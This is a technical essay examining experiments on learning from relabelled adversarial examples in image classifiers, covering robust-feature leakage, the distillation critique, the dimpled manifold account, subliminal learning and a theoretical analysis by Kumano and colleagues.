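The 23.5 percent result shows that robust features do leak into D_rand. Goh calls this figure a weak lower bound, because ten weighted sums capture very little of what an object looks like. A robust deep network responds to shapes and textures that no weighted sum of pixels can detect, and these may leak too.

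Goh's 23.5 percent is a lower bound on the accuracy available from leaked robust features, but the ResNet-50 may have relied on them less. Goh's linear model had nothing else to learn from, while the ResNet-50 also had the fragile patterns. His test therefore does not establish his claim that robust features explain at least 23.5 percent of the accuracy. That figure also includes the 10 percent that guessing would give, so the leaked features add 13.5 points.

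Goh writes "23.5% (out of 88%)", which does not match the 63.3 percent that Ilyas and colleagues report for D_rand on CIFAR-10. They originally wrote that robust features in D_rand are uncorrelated with the new label, and later, citing Goh, allowed for a slight correlation. A later correction probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because 63.3 percent already appears in the version with the original wording. Goh may have mistakenly copied one of their two other results that round to 88 percent. These are the 87.9 percent for D_rand on Restricted ImageNet and the 87.68 percent on CIFAR-10 from the companion experiment in which images imitate other images. His 44 percent for D_det is correct for CIFAR-10.

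The error makes leakage look less important than it is. The 13.5 points are about a quarter of the 53.3 points by which the ResNet-50 trained on D_rand beat guessing, but about a sixth of 88 percent.

The linear model trained on D_det scored below chance on clean images because the ten features still indicated the original class after the attack, so the model learned to match each class's features with the shifted label. If its remaining answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes, including the correct one, a score of 6.81 percent would mean that it gave the shifted label for about 39 percent of clean images.

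Goh's threshold of 0.25 is half the budget used to make the relabelled sets, so a feature can be robust at his threshold but not at the full budget. Suppose a linear feature has E[y·f(x)] = 0.3 and ‖w‖₂ = 0.8. A perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the average to 0.1, so Goh would count the feature as robust. A perturbation of length 0.5 can lower it to −0.1, so the MIT team would count it as non-robust. Some of what Goh measured could therefore be non-robust features in the team's sense, although the low D_det score suggests that the attack did not reverse most of his features.

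### What deterministic targets rule out

Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage does not affect their main thesis, because D_det "explicitly controls" for it. They think D_rand still shows that PGD alters features of the data, and that models can learn from images that look mislabelled or meaningless to people. The first claim holds even with leakage, since a leaked feature is still a feature of the data. But if the network learns from faint traces of visible patterns, the images shouldn't be called meaningless.

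Goh's linear probe can't rule out leakage through features that only a deep network can compute. But the team's argument about D_det doesn't depend on the probe, because with two classes every robust feature has to point away from the new label, however complicated a function of the image it is.

The argument is weaker with ten classes, because telling animals from vehicles can give a score of up to 20 percent on D_det, but the MIT team's score is far higher.

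Another gap is that a network can combine robust features into a fragile one. For example, it could respond to whether a cat's face looks very slightly less like a cat's than usual. This combination would count as non-robust under the definition, so if it also helped classify clean images, it would support the MIT team's thesis. But the network would still be responding to small changes in patterns that people can see.

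The scores on the two sets also give a rough ceiling for leakage. Without leakage, a network trained on D_rand would still have the fragile patterns to learn from, and the visible content would favour no label. It should do at least as well as a network trained on D_det, where most of the visible content is misleading. In the MIT team's results, leakage can therefore account for at most about 20 of the 63.3 points. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports scores of 62.0 and 33.4 percent, which put the ceiling at about 29 points. These ceilings are loose, partly because training settings can affect the two scores differently and partly because D_det's visible content isn't entirely misleading.

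### Probes based on deep networks

With a robust source model, a network reached 25.2 percent on D_rand, which is close to Goh's 23.5 percent. This result is one indication of how much deep robust features can leak, because the attack directly alters the patterns a robust network uses.

Park and colleagues adapted Goh's procedure to features from both standard and robust deep networks. They applied it to universal perturbations with random targets and found more usable signal than leakage could account for. But a new network learns much less from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones, so the result doesn't measure leakage in the original relabelled sets.

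*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* includes a more direct test, although the experiment was designed for another purpose. It applies the procedure from the MIT team's companion experiment, which alters one image to imitate another, to the test images instead of the training images. When the procedure uses a standard network, the altered image still looks like the starting photograph, which is unrelated to the label.

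They made several such test sets from CIFAR-10, using networks trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes, and tried four kinds of ResNet-50 on them:

| Classifier tested | Clean images | Imitating a standard network | Robust network, ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Robust (ε = 1/2) | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
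| Trained on D_rand | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained on D_det | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The column for images that imitate a standard network is the most useful for judging leakage. The robust classifier scored 9.9 percent there, which is chance, presumably because it recognised the starting photograph. A network that had learned only from leaked robust features would also score at chance, since it too would classify by the visible content. Yet the D_rand classifier scored 38.8 percent and the D_det classifier 31.8 percent, so they must have learned patterns that the robust network doesn't respond to.

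The D_det classifier did almost 10 points better on these strange images than on clean photographs. The visible content of the strange images comes from unrelated photographs and isn't consistent evidence for the shifted label, so the fragile patterns determine the classifier's prediction more often.

These altered images may also contain quirks of the standard network used to make them. If the same network produced the training perturbations, the new classifiers could have learned some of those quirks. But quirks can't fully explain the link between the images and their labels, because a standard classifier trained on ordinary photographs scored 58.3 percent on the altered images.

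The researchers repeated the tests with a ResNet-20 on small images from a nine-group version of ImageNet. The robust classifier scored 44.1 percent on the images that imitate a standard network, far above chance. These images may well contain robust clues to the label, so the CIFAR-10 version is the cleaner test.

### Whether fragile patterns are parts of visible ones

The experiment was originally meant to find out what non-robust features respond to. They might respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to the objects, such as a trace left by the cameras used to photograph one class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that many of them instead respond to small parts of the visible object, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A small perturbation can disrupt such a detail without hiding the animal. The paper describes these fragile features as entangled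 with robust ones.

Its evidence comes from the test images that imitate robust networks. These images are designed so that only robust features should predict their labels. A classifier that had learned only fragile features should therefore fail on these images, unless the fragile features respond to parts of the same visible patterns.

The D_rand classifier scored between 21.4 and 23.4 percent on these sets, about twice the rate of guessing. Leakage could explain this just as well as entanglement could, since leaked robust features would help on exactly these images, and Goh's ten features were enough to reach 23.5 percent accuracy on clean images.

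The researchers recognised this problem and used D_det as a control. Without entanglement, they argue, the misleading visible content should push the D_det classifier below chance, so any score above chance must come from entangled features. It scored between 11.1 and 14.3 percent. With 10,000 test images, even 11.1 percent is probably not luck, but entanglement isn't the only possible cause. Depending on how the labels were permuted, a network could do better than that just by telling animals from vehicles. The same classifier scored only 21.9 percent on clean images, barely more than that distinction could give under the MIT team's permutation.

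On the nine ImageNet groups, the D_det classifier scored between 21.8 and 24.4 percent on the images that imitate robust networks, about twice the 11 percent expected from guessing evenly among the groups. But these are the same groups as in Restricted ImageNet, and if the test images are as unbalanced as they are there, more than half show dogs. A program that answered "dog" for a random third of the images and guessed evenly among the other groups for the rest would score about 23 percent.

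The standard classifier's scores add some support. It did better on images that imitate a slightly robust network (79.9 percent at ε = 1/16) than on those that imitate another standard network (58.3 percent). The researchers take this to suggest that different networks share robust features more than fragile ones. But images that imitate a standard network also stay closer to the starting photograph, whose visible content can mislead the classifier, and this could explain at least part of the difference.

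Entanglement is plausible, but these experiments don't show how common it is. It wouldn't weaken the MIT team's central claim, because a fragile detail of a dog's nose is still a useful, non-robust feature. But it would undermine the 2019 abstract's description of non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", because a perturbation can look like noise even when the pattern it disturbs is a small part of something people recognise easily.

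## Whether the new classifier is copying the source model

All the information D_rand contains about the real classes came from the source model, which was trained on correct labels. The new classifier might therefore score well because it picks up that model's behaviour. Wallace (2019) argued this in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, part of the *Distill* discussion. He called the experiment an indirect form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that the first behaves like the second.

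When PGD succeeds, the source model classifies the perturbed cat image as "ship", which is also the label the image gets, though a person would call it wrong. Except where the attack fails, the new classifier therefore trains on images labelled with the source model's predictions, as in distillation.

Wallace says that information leaks out because a trained model generated the labels, which is true of his own experiments. In the MIT team's datasets, the labels come from a random draw or a fixed rule. The source model only shapes the perturbations, so the information must enter through the pixels.

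### Learning from a network's mistakes

In his main test, Wallace left the images unaltered. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes over the data, after which it classified 62.5 percent of the training images and 63.1 percent of the test images correctly. He relabelled all 50,000 training images with its predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A fully trained network would have left very few, because it fits nearly the whole training set. He then trained a second ResNet-18, starting from new random weights, on the mislabelled images for 50 passes. It scored 49.7 percent on the clean test set, so its advantage over guessing was about three quarters of the first network's.

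Suppose, for example, that the first network distinguishes cats from dogs only by how pointed their ears look. Its mistakes are cats with floppy-looking ears, which it labels "dog", and dogs with pointed ears, which it labels "cat". In a training set made of these mistakes and the first network's labels, ear shape always predicts the label. A new network that learns to use only ear shape will give the same answers as the first on new photographs, and so be equally accurate.

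The same training set also supports the opposite rule, because every cat in it is labelled "dog", as in a two-class D_det. A network that recognised cats by their whole shape could fit the labels by classifying them as dogs, and it would fail on clean images. Wallace's second network probably relied on simpler cues, because those are what a network learns in its first two passes.

Engstrom and colleagues explain his result in much the same way. A moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on that mistake also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

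Ears and green backgrounds are visible features, so the network in Wallace's test can learn without relying on fragile patterns. The test shows that a network can learn the classes from wrongly labelled images without any perturbations, and Wallace concludes that the perturbations in the MIT experiment "are not necessary to enable learning". But this holds only when the wrong labels are a model's predictions for the unaltered images. A network trained on either of the MIT team's relabelled sets would not learn the right classes if the perturbations were removed.

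In another experiment, Wallace used training images that contained none of the test classes. He trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits to 99.1 percent accuracy, then used it to label the training images of FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. It labelled one dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these labelled clothing images classified 91.04 percent of MNIST's test digits correctly, or 94.5 percent when Wallace rescaled the clothing images using the mean and variance of the digit images. This is his best evidence that one network can acquire much of another's behaviour from labels that make no sense to people.

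He also illustrated this in two dimensions. He scattered 32 points at random over a square with sides of length 1, gave each point one of two labels at random, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 along each axis to make the network change its answers, and trained a new network on the moved points with the changed labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time.

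Since the labels were random, no pattern could predict the label of a fresh point, so the new network must have recovered part of the boundary the first one had memorised. But this example is a poor guide to photographs. A square extending 0.12 to each side of a point contains nearly two of the other 31 points on average, so a moved point can easily end up beside one that already had its new label. CIFAR-10 photographs are usually many times farther apart than the perturbation budget of 0.5, so a perturbed cat stays close to its own original and far from any real ship.

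### What the reply rules out

Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network can't be copying the source model's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. They are right about the weights, but ordinary distillation also works across architectures. *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (2019) describes its standard use, which is to train a small network to mimic the predictions of a large group of networks. The paper also distils models using unlabelled images that look different from the original data. A distilled network reproduces the relation between inputs and outputs, which networks with very different weights can share, so success across architectures doesn't rule out this kind of copying. Wallace wrote that the new model somewhat recovers the original's features, and never claimed that it copied the weights.

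The MIT team replied that copying features is what it had proposed. It argued that in World 1, where perturbations only exploit quirks, the new classifier would do badly on clean images. The team also described ordinary training as distillation from the people who labelled the photographs.

This argument assumes that a network can't learn the source model's useful behaviour by imitating that model's response to useless patterns. The assumption is reasonable when the two networks start from unrelated weights, but research on subliminal learning has since shown that it can fail when they start from the same weights.

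The team also doubted that a set of the source model's predictions could determine a deep network. It wrote that d + 1 labelled points are enough to determine a linear classifier in d dimensions, although strictly this requires the classifier's scores, because labels alone only narrow down where the boundary can be. Deep networks have a much larger VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. The team said that this number exceeds the size of the training set, so networks that agree on all the training images can still disagree elsewhere. It also cited Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

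But correct labels don't fully determine how a deep network behaves on new images either, and networks trained on them still generalise well. The images and labels rule out some behaviours, and the tendencies of network training determine which of the remaining ones the network learns. Wallace's clothing experiment suggests that these tendencies can be enough to recover another network's behaviour, at least on a task as easy as reading digits.

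### Why agreement with the source model is not enough

Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are a more serious problem for Wallace's account. The labels on the perturbed images match the source model's predictions almost perfectly, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the classes.

A defender of the distillation view could answer that distillation depends on which inputs the source model labels, and that Nakkiran's images come from where that model is least typical. This answer works less well for the universal perturbations that Park and colleagues studied. They did not design these perturbations to avoid transfer, and the labels also matched the source model's answers, but a new network still learned much less from these perturbations than from ordinary ones.

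Anyone who holds the distillation view therefore needs to explain which of the source model's answers another network can learn from. The natural explanation, which is close to the MIT team's own, is that the useful answers depend on patterns that many networks learn from the data. Ordinary perturbations often transfer to separately trained networks, which can't have copied their response from the source model because they never trained on its answers. The networks must have learned something in common from the photographs, and the clean test scores suggest that it also helps them classify new photographs.

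The control with a robust source model doesn't favour either view. Most attacks on that model probably failed, in which case both views predict that the new network will learn little.

The remaining disagreement is about how closely the new classifier follows this particular source model. The MIT team sees the source model mainly as a tool for finding patterns that exist in the photographs. Wallace thinks the new classifier approximates the source model, including its peculiarities, and is accurate because the source model is accurate.

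Comparing the mistakes of the source model and the new classifier would help to separate these views. If the source model misclassifies a deer in the test set as a horse, a classifier that copied its peculiarities should also tend to make that mistake. Independently trained networks share some mistakes too, because some photographs are confusing. A fair comparison therefore needs a third network that is about as accurate as the new classifier but was trained without the source model. Neither Wallace's comment nor the team's reply reports how often the source model and the new classifier agree.

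### The dimpled manifold account

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer a geometric explanation in which the new network learns almost the same decision boundary as the source model. They picture natural images as on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An adversarial perturbation moves an image off the surface and through the nearby boundary.

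Shamir and colleagues apply this picture to a two-class version of the experiment, with cats and guacamole. Let the surface be at height 0, let h be the depth of a dimple, and let every point above the boundary count as a cat. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The source model's boundary is at −h where the cats are and at +h where the guacamole images are.
2. The attack moves cats down to −2h and guacamole up to +2h, and each image takes the other class's label.
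3. The new network's boundary first settles on the moved images, at −2h and +2h.
4. The moved cats now have the label "guacamole" and must lie below the boundary, so it rises there to −h. The moved guacamole images must lie above it, so it falls there to +h.

The new network's boundary is in the same place as the source model's. An unperturbed cat, at height 0, lies above the boundary, so the new network correctly classifies it as a cat.

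This can work even if nothing in the perturbations resembles the target class. Shamir and colleagues nevertheless call their view complementary to the MIT team's, and associate the directions leading off the surface with non-robust features. Whether the two views agree depends on how closely natural images follow the surface. If the images never vary in the directions leading off it, no pattern there can help predict the class. If they vary slightly, and that variation correlates with the class, those directions contain useful non-robust features. Shamir's team approximates the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, but this can't settle the question because compression may discard these slight variations.

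Their explanation also has a gap. A flat boundary at height 0 would separate the moved images perfectly, and every clean image would lie exactly on it. The argument therefore works only if the boundary stays closer to the moved images than separating them requires.

The argument also relies on there being only two classes, so that an image that isn't guacamole must be a cat. In the CIFAR-10 version of D_det, every training image of a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learns that an unperturbed cat is not a deer still has nine classes to choose from, and the argument doesn't explain why it should so often choose "cat". Shamir and colleagues also leave open why perturbations transfer between architectures, although the MIT team compared five architectures and found that perturbations transferred better to those that learned better from D_det.

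### Subliminal learning

Since 2025, researchers have studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a version that Cloud and colleagues had introduced, which uses MNIST digits. A teacher network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that its training ignores. A student network then trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. During training, it never sees a digit, a correct label or the teacher's scores for the digits. When both networks had started from the same random weights, the student classified 75.16 percent of test digits correctly. With different starting weights it scored 9.52 percent, which is about chance.

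A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, θ_T the teacher's final weights, and J the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights. If training has moved the teacher only a little, its extra outputs differ from the student's by about J(θ_T − θ₀). One gradient step of size η on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

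η · Jᵀ J (θ_T − θ₀).

The inner product of this change with θ_T − θ₀ is η‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖₂², which is never negative. Matching the extra outputs therefore tends to move the student's weights, including those that also affect the digit scores, in the direction that training moved the teacher's. This isn't guaranteed if the student and teacher start from unrelated weights.

The effect also disappears if the teacher moves too far from the shared start. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used three extra outputs and varied the teacher's learning rate:

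| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At the highest rate shown, the teacher was still accurate. Its extra outputs carried 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 at the lowest rate, but the student could no longer use that information.

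These experiments expose a weakness in the MIT team's argument about World 1. A student trained on random noise, which contains no features of handwritten digits, still learned to classify digits. A good score on clean images alone doesn't prove that the training inputs contained useful features. But shared starting weights can't explain the relabelling experiment, because networks with different architectures also learned from D_det.

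In language models, a weaker form of subliminal learning can occur even when the teacher and student have different starting weights. In the usual test, researchers give a teacher model a preference for some animal and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may then acquire the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small models from the Pythia family. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

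Model family also made a large difference in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers, compared with only a few percent for a Llama student trained on the same sequences.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that models need the same starting weights when the structures that carry a trait don't arise naturally from training on similar data. Most of the patterns that PGD uses on CIFAR-10 probably do arise naturally, since separately trained networks respond to them. If so, a new classifier can learn them whatever its starting weights.

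## A mathematical account of learning from perturbations

Kumano and colleagues gave the first proof that a new classifier can learn the classes from relabelled adversarial examples. The proof covers a small network with two classes and gives a formula for what the new classifier learns. In this setting, every perturbation is a weighted sum of the source model's training images, so it contains information about all of them.

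### Why the perturbation contains the training images

The network has one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x).

The function φ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights wⱼ but not the output weights aⱼ, half of which are fixed at 1/√m and half at −1/√m. Labels are +1 or −1, and the network's prediction is the sign of f. Training is modelled as gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps, and runs forever.

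Kumano and colleagues build on a 2023 theorem by Spencer Frei and colleagues about training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. For N images of equal length R, no inner product may exceed γ³R²/(3N) in size. The trained network then gives the same answers as the sign of a linear function,

F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z),

where the λₙ are positive weights. The decision boundary is therefore flat, even though the network itself isn't linear. A new image z gets the answer +1 if, on balance, it has more in common with the training images labelled +1.

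An attack on a linear function has the same best direction everywhere, which here is q = Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ. To push image n towards its target tₙ, the attack adds

ηₙ = ε tₙ q/‖q‖.

If the weights are equal and the classes are the same size, q points from the average image of one class to the average image of the other. Perturbing a dog image towards "cat" then adds a small amount of the average cat image and removes a small amount of the average dog image. The training images don't cancel in the sum because they are nearly orthogonal.

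All images with the same target get the same perturbation. The theorem therefore describes universal perturbations, the kind that taught a new network much less in Park and colleagues' experiments. (An appendix treats attacks on the network itself, where the pattern also depends on the original class.)

### The new classifier's boundary

The new classifier trains on the images xₙ + ηₙ with labels tₙ. If these perturbed images are also nearly orthogonal, the same theorem gives its boundary, with new weights λ′ₙ. The target tₙ appears twice in the part that comes from the perturbation, once as the label and once in the direction of the attack, and tₙ² = 1. Every perturbation therefore teaches the same thing, whatever its target. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

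G(z) = Σₙ λ′ₙ tₙ (xₙ·z) / Σₙ λ′ₙ + ε F(z)/‖q‖.

The image term, before the plus sign, is what the new classifier learns from the visible content under the new labels. The perturbation term, after the plus sign, is the source model's function F multiplied by a positive number, so its sign always matches the source model's answer. The new classifier can disagree with the source model only if the image term has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude.

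When the targets are random, the contributions to the image term have random signs and mostly cancel. Kumano and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of images and pixel values grow, the two classifiers agree on a test image with probability at least 99.99 percent. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. The proof also assumes that the contributions to F(z) don't largely cancel, meaning that the source model favours one class fairly clearly.

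### The formula with numbers

Suppose 1,000 training images are exactly orthogonal and each has length 55.4, the length of a list of 3,072 numbers that are each +1 or −1. Suppose also that the weights are equal, ε is 0.5, and a test image z satisfies xₙ·z = c·yₙ for every n, with c positive. Every training image then pushes the prediction toward +1.

Then F(z) = 1,000λc and ‖q‖ = λ × 55.4 × √1,000, or about 1,752λ. The perturbation term is 0.5 × 1,000c/1,752, or about 0.29c. The image term is the average of tₙyₙc:

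| Targets | Image term | Perturbation term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | typically ±0.03c | 0.29c | about 0.25c to 0.32c |
| Every label flipped | −c | 0.29c | −0.71c |

With random targets, the perturbations easily outweigh the visible content, because the average of 1,000 random signs is typically only about 1/√1,000 in size. If every label is flipped, the visible content of all 1,000 images supports the wrong answer and outweighs the perturbations.

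The result is different for an unperturbed training image, whose inner product is about 3,072 with itself and zero with the other images. The image term contributes 3.07 towards the image's new label, while the perturbations contribute 0.88 towards its original label. The new classifier has effectively memorised this image, which is one of the theorem's exceptions.

These numbers illustrate the formula but don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the perturbed images to be nearly orthogonal, but the perturbations all lie along one line, so adding them makes the images overlap. For this example, the paper's condition allows a budget of at most about 0.015, even with the most favourable γ. The perturbation term would then be below 0.01c, which is smaller than the typical image term with random targets. The theorem addresses this by letting N grow. At the largest allowed budget,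 the perturbation term stays at about 0.008c while the random image term shrinks as 1/√N, so the perturbation term would typically be larger after roughly 14,000 orthogonal images.

The example also shows that class information in a perturbation need not be fragile. Each training image lies 55.4/√1,000, or 1.75, from the source model's boundary, so an attack with ε = 0.5 doesn't change its classification of any of them. The pattern q is therefore a robust feature of these images by the MIT team's definition, and a model trained on the perturbed images learns the classes because q leaks into the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider whether perturbations are robust or non-robust. Their theorem therefore explains how a perturbation can carry what the source model learned, but it isn't evidence for non-robust features.

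### The difficulty with flipped labels

The theory is much weaker for flipped labels, the two-class version of D_det.

In the worked example, the perturbations overcome flipped labels only if ε is greater than 1.75, which is also the budget at which the attack starts to fool the source model. More generally, Kumano and colleagues show that with fixed targets, as the dataset and the images get larger, the two terms grow at the same rate (again assuming that the contributions don't largely cancel). They take this to mean that learning remains feasible, since the image term doesn't outgrow the perturbation term, though equal growth also gives the perturbations no increasing advantage.

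To explain the flipped case, an appendix further assumes that each image is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part, and that the boundary from standard training depends only on the non-robust parts. The attack then uses its whole perturbation budget on those parts. In the worked example, if the non-robust parts have length s and the test image overlaps only with them, the perturbation term becomes 0.5 × √1,000 × c/s, or 15.8c/s, while the image term is still −c. The perturbation term outweighs the image term if s is below 15.8, a little over a quarter of the image's length.

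The appendix makes the stronger claim that the perturbation term outgrows the image term as images are added. This seems to rely on the cancellation that random targets produce. With flipped labels, each image still has its own non-robust part, now paired with the wrong label, and these contributions add up. The assumption also presupposes much of what D_det was built to test.

### Perturbations on noise

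A photograph can contain stray information about its new label. Kumano and colleagues give the example of a frog picture labelled "horse" with horses in the background. They therefore also study perturbations added to uniform random noise. The inner product of this noise with any fixed test image is close to zero, so the image term is small for nearly every input, and the theorem holds without the assumption about cancellation.

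Their first test was entirely artificial. The source model's training set was 1,000 images of random noise with random labels. The researchers then perturbed fresh noise images towards random targets, with an L2 budget of 0.78 at the largest image size, and trained a new network on them. Its accuracy on the source model's 1,000 training images rose with both the number and the size of the perturbed images:

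| Perturbed noise images | Values per image | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 52% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 54% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% |

Without perturbations, accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The theorem about noise requires the number of values per image to exceed the square of the number of perturbed images. The experiment that reached 99 percent was far from meeting this condition, so the effect apparently holds more generally than the theorem proves.

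The labels were random, as in Wallace's experiment with 32 random points, so the new network could only recover what the source model had memorised. The theorem's "class features" are therefore whatever the source model learned from its training images, whether or not it generalises to new data. This fits Wallace's distillation account at least as well as the MIT team's. Agreement with the source model implies accuracy on real photographs only if the source model is itself accurate on them.

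### A few pixels, and real datasets

The theory also covers sparse perturbations, which change a limited number of pixels by any amount. The attack changes the pixels where q is largest, so the perturbation is still a weighted sum of training images, with the remaining pixels set to zero. On the artificial data, changing 500 of 10,000 values gave 93 percent accuracy, changing 10 gave 64 percent, and changing one gave 51 percent. The paper's abstract mentions perturbations of "a few pixels", but its argument that their effect dominates requires the altered pixels to remain a fixed share of the image as images get larger.

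On real datasets the researchers used deep networks, a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, so these results test the phenomenon more than the theorem. For noise, unlike for the original images, they drew the random targets from all ten classes:

| Dataset | Limit on the attack | Original images, random targets | Original images, deterministic targets | Noise |
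| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 pixels | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| | L2, 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| | L∞, 0.3 | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 35 pixels | 10.5% | 1.31% | 26.2% |
| | L2, 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| | L∞, 0.3 | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |
| | L2, 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| | L∞, 0.1 | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |

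The CIFAR-10 row with an L2 budget of 0.5 nearly repeats the original experiment. Its deterministic score is within a point of the MIT team's, and its random-target score is about 14 points higher. The L∞ limit of 0.1 gave an even higher deterministic score, but it lets every pixel value change by about 25 levels out of 255, which a person could easily notice.

The CIFAR-10 network learned a good deal from sparse perturbations when the targets were random. With deterministic targets it scored 16.8 percent, which a network could reach just by telling animals from vehicles. On FashionMNIST, the network learned almost nothing from sparse perturbations added to the original images, but it did learn from those added to noise. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels can't override a garment that fills much of the picture.

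Networks trained on perturbed noise scored well above chance on digits and clothing. Starting from noise removes the class content of the underlying picture, but it doesn't prevent robust feature leakage, since an attack could still draw a faint stroke of a "7" on the noise. The noise experiments failed completely on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that noise is too unlike photographs for a network to learn usable patterns from it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT team's companion experiment reached 45.6 percent from noise, though with no stated perturbation budget.

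### Wide networks and arbitrary training data

The orthogonality condition excludes ordinary image datasets. It requires the training images to be linearly independent, so there can't be more images than values per image, and CIFAR-10 has about 16 times too many. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, by the same researchers later in 2024, removes the condition. The network still has one hidden layer ("two-layer" counts the output layer), but training can stop at any time and the attack is a single ordinary gradient step against the network itself. The source model and the new network start from independent random weights.

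In exchange, the hidden layer has to be very wide. Each weight in a wide enough network moves so little during training that, for a given image, nearly every hidden unit stays on or off as it was at the start. Researchers call this lazy training, and it makes the network's behaviour simple enough to calculate. With the simplest loss in the paper, which just rewards a larger score for the correct label, the required width grows with the square of the number of values per image times the square of the total training time. For CIFAR-10, the first factor alone is over 9 million.

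With that loss, the source model's gradient at image xₙ, which the attack follows towards +1 or reverses towards −1, points along

(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ.

Here T is the source model's training time and ξₙ is a remainder left by its random starting weights. For an ordinary ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised unit is active for both images. This probability is higher for similar images, so a perturbation contains more of the training images that resemble the one being attacked. The sum can grow with the training time and the square root of the number of values in an image, while the remainder stays nearly constant. Longer training and larger images can therefore make the remainder a smaller part of the perturbation, leaving it closer to a pure mixture of the training data.

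*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) had already reported a result consistent with this account. Three wide two-layer networks trained on each dataset from different random initializations had almost the same loss gradients. An attack on one such network should therefore work on the others, and the perturbation it adds to an image should depend little on the initial weights.

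The main theorems concern random targets and give three conditions under which the new network agrees with the source model on a test image z:

- The source model's approximate score for z, F̂(z), is far enough from zero.
- The new network's approximate score, Ĝ(z), is also far enough from zero. A larger budget, more training images and longer training all lower this threshold, though none of them can remove it alone.
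- The two approximate scores have the same sign.

Both scores are weighted sums of the same votes, yₖ(xₖ·z), with different positive weights. The scores have the same sign if all the votes agree, as they do for the test image in the worked example, but can have different signs if the votes are split evenly between the classes. The paper says its results hold for any data distribution. This is true of the training set, but whether a particular test image meets the conditions still depends on the data.

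The theorems cover training on the perturbations alone and training on the perturbed images. Training on the perturbed images takes more samples, because the visible content adds random variation that has to average out. The perturbation budget should also grow with the square root of the number of values in an image, which means changing each value by a fixed amount. Budgets scale this way in practice, but the first theorem didn't allow it.

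The experiments used random Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, MNIST's 1s and 2s, and FashionMNIST's T-shirts and ankle boots. Agreement generally improved with more values per image, and about 100 hidden units were enough on high-dimensional Gaussian data, far fewer than the theorem requires. In the Gaussian test where the classes did not really differ, the perturbations had length 0.1 when used alone and up to 10 when added to images of typical length 100. The charts show the best result from several learning rates.

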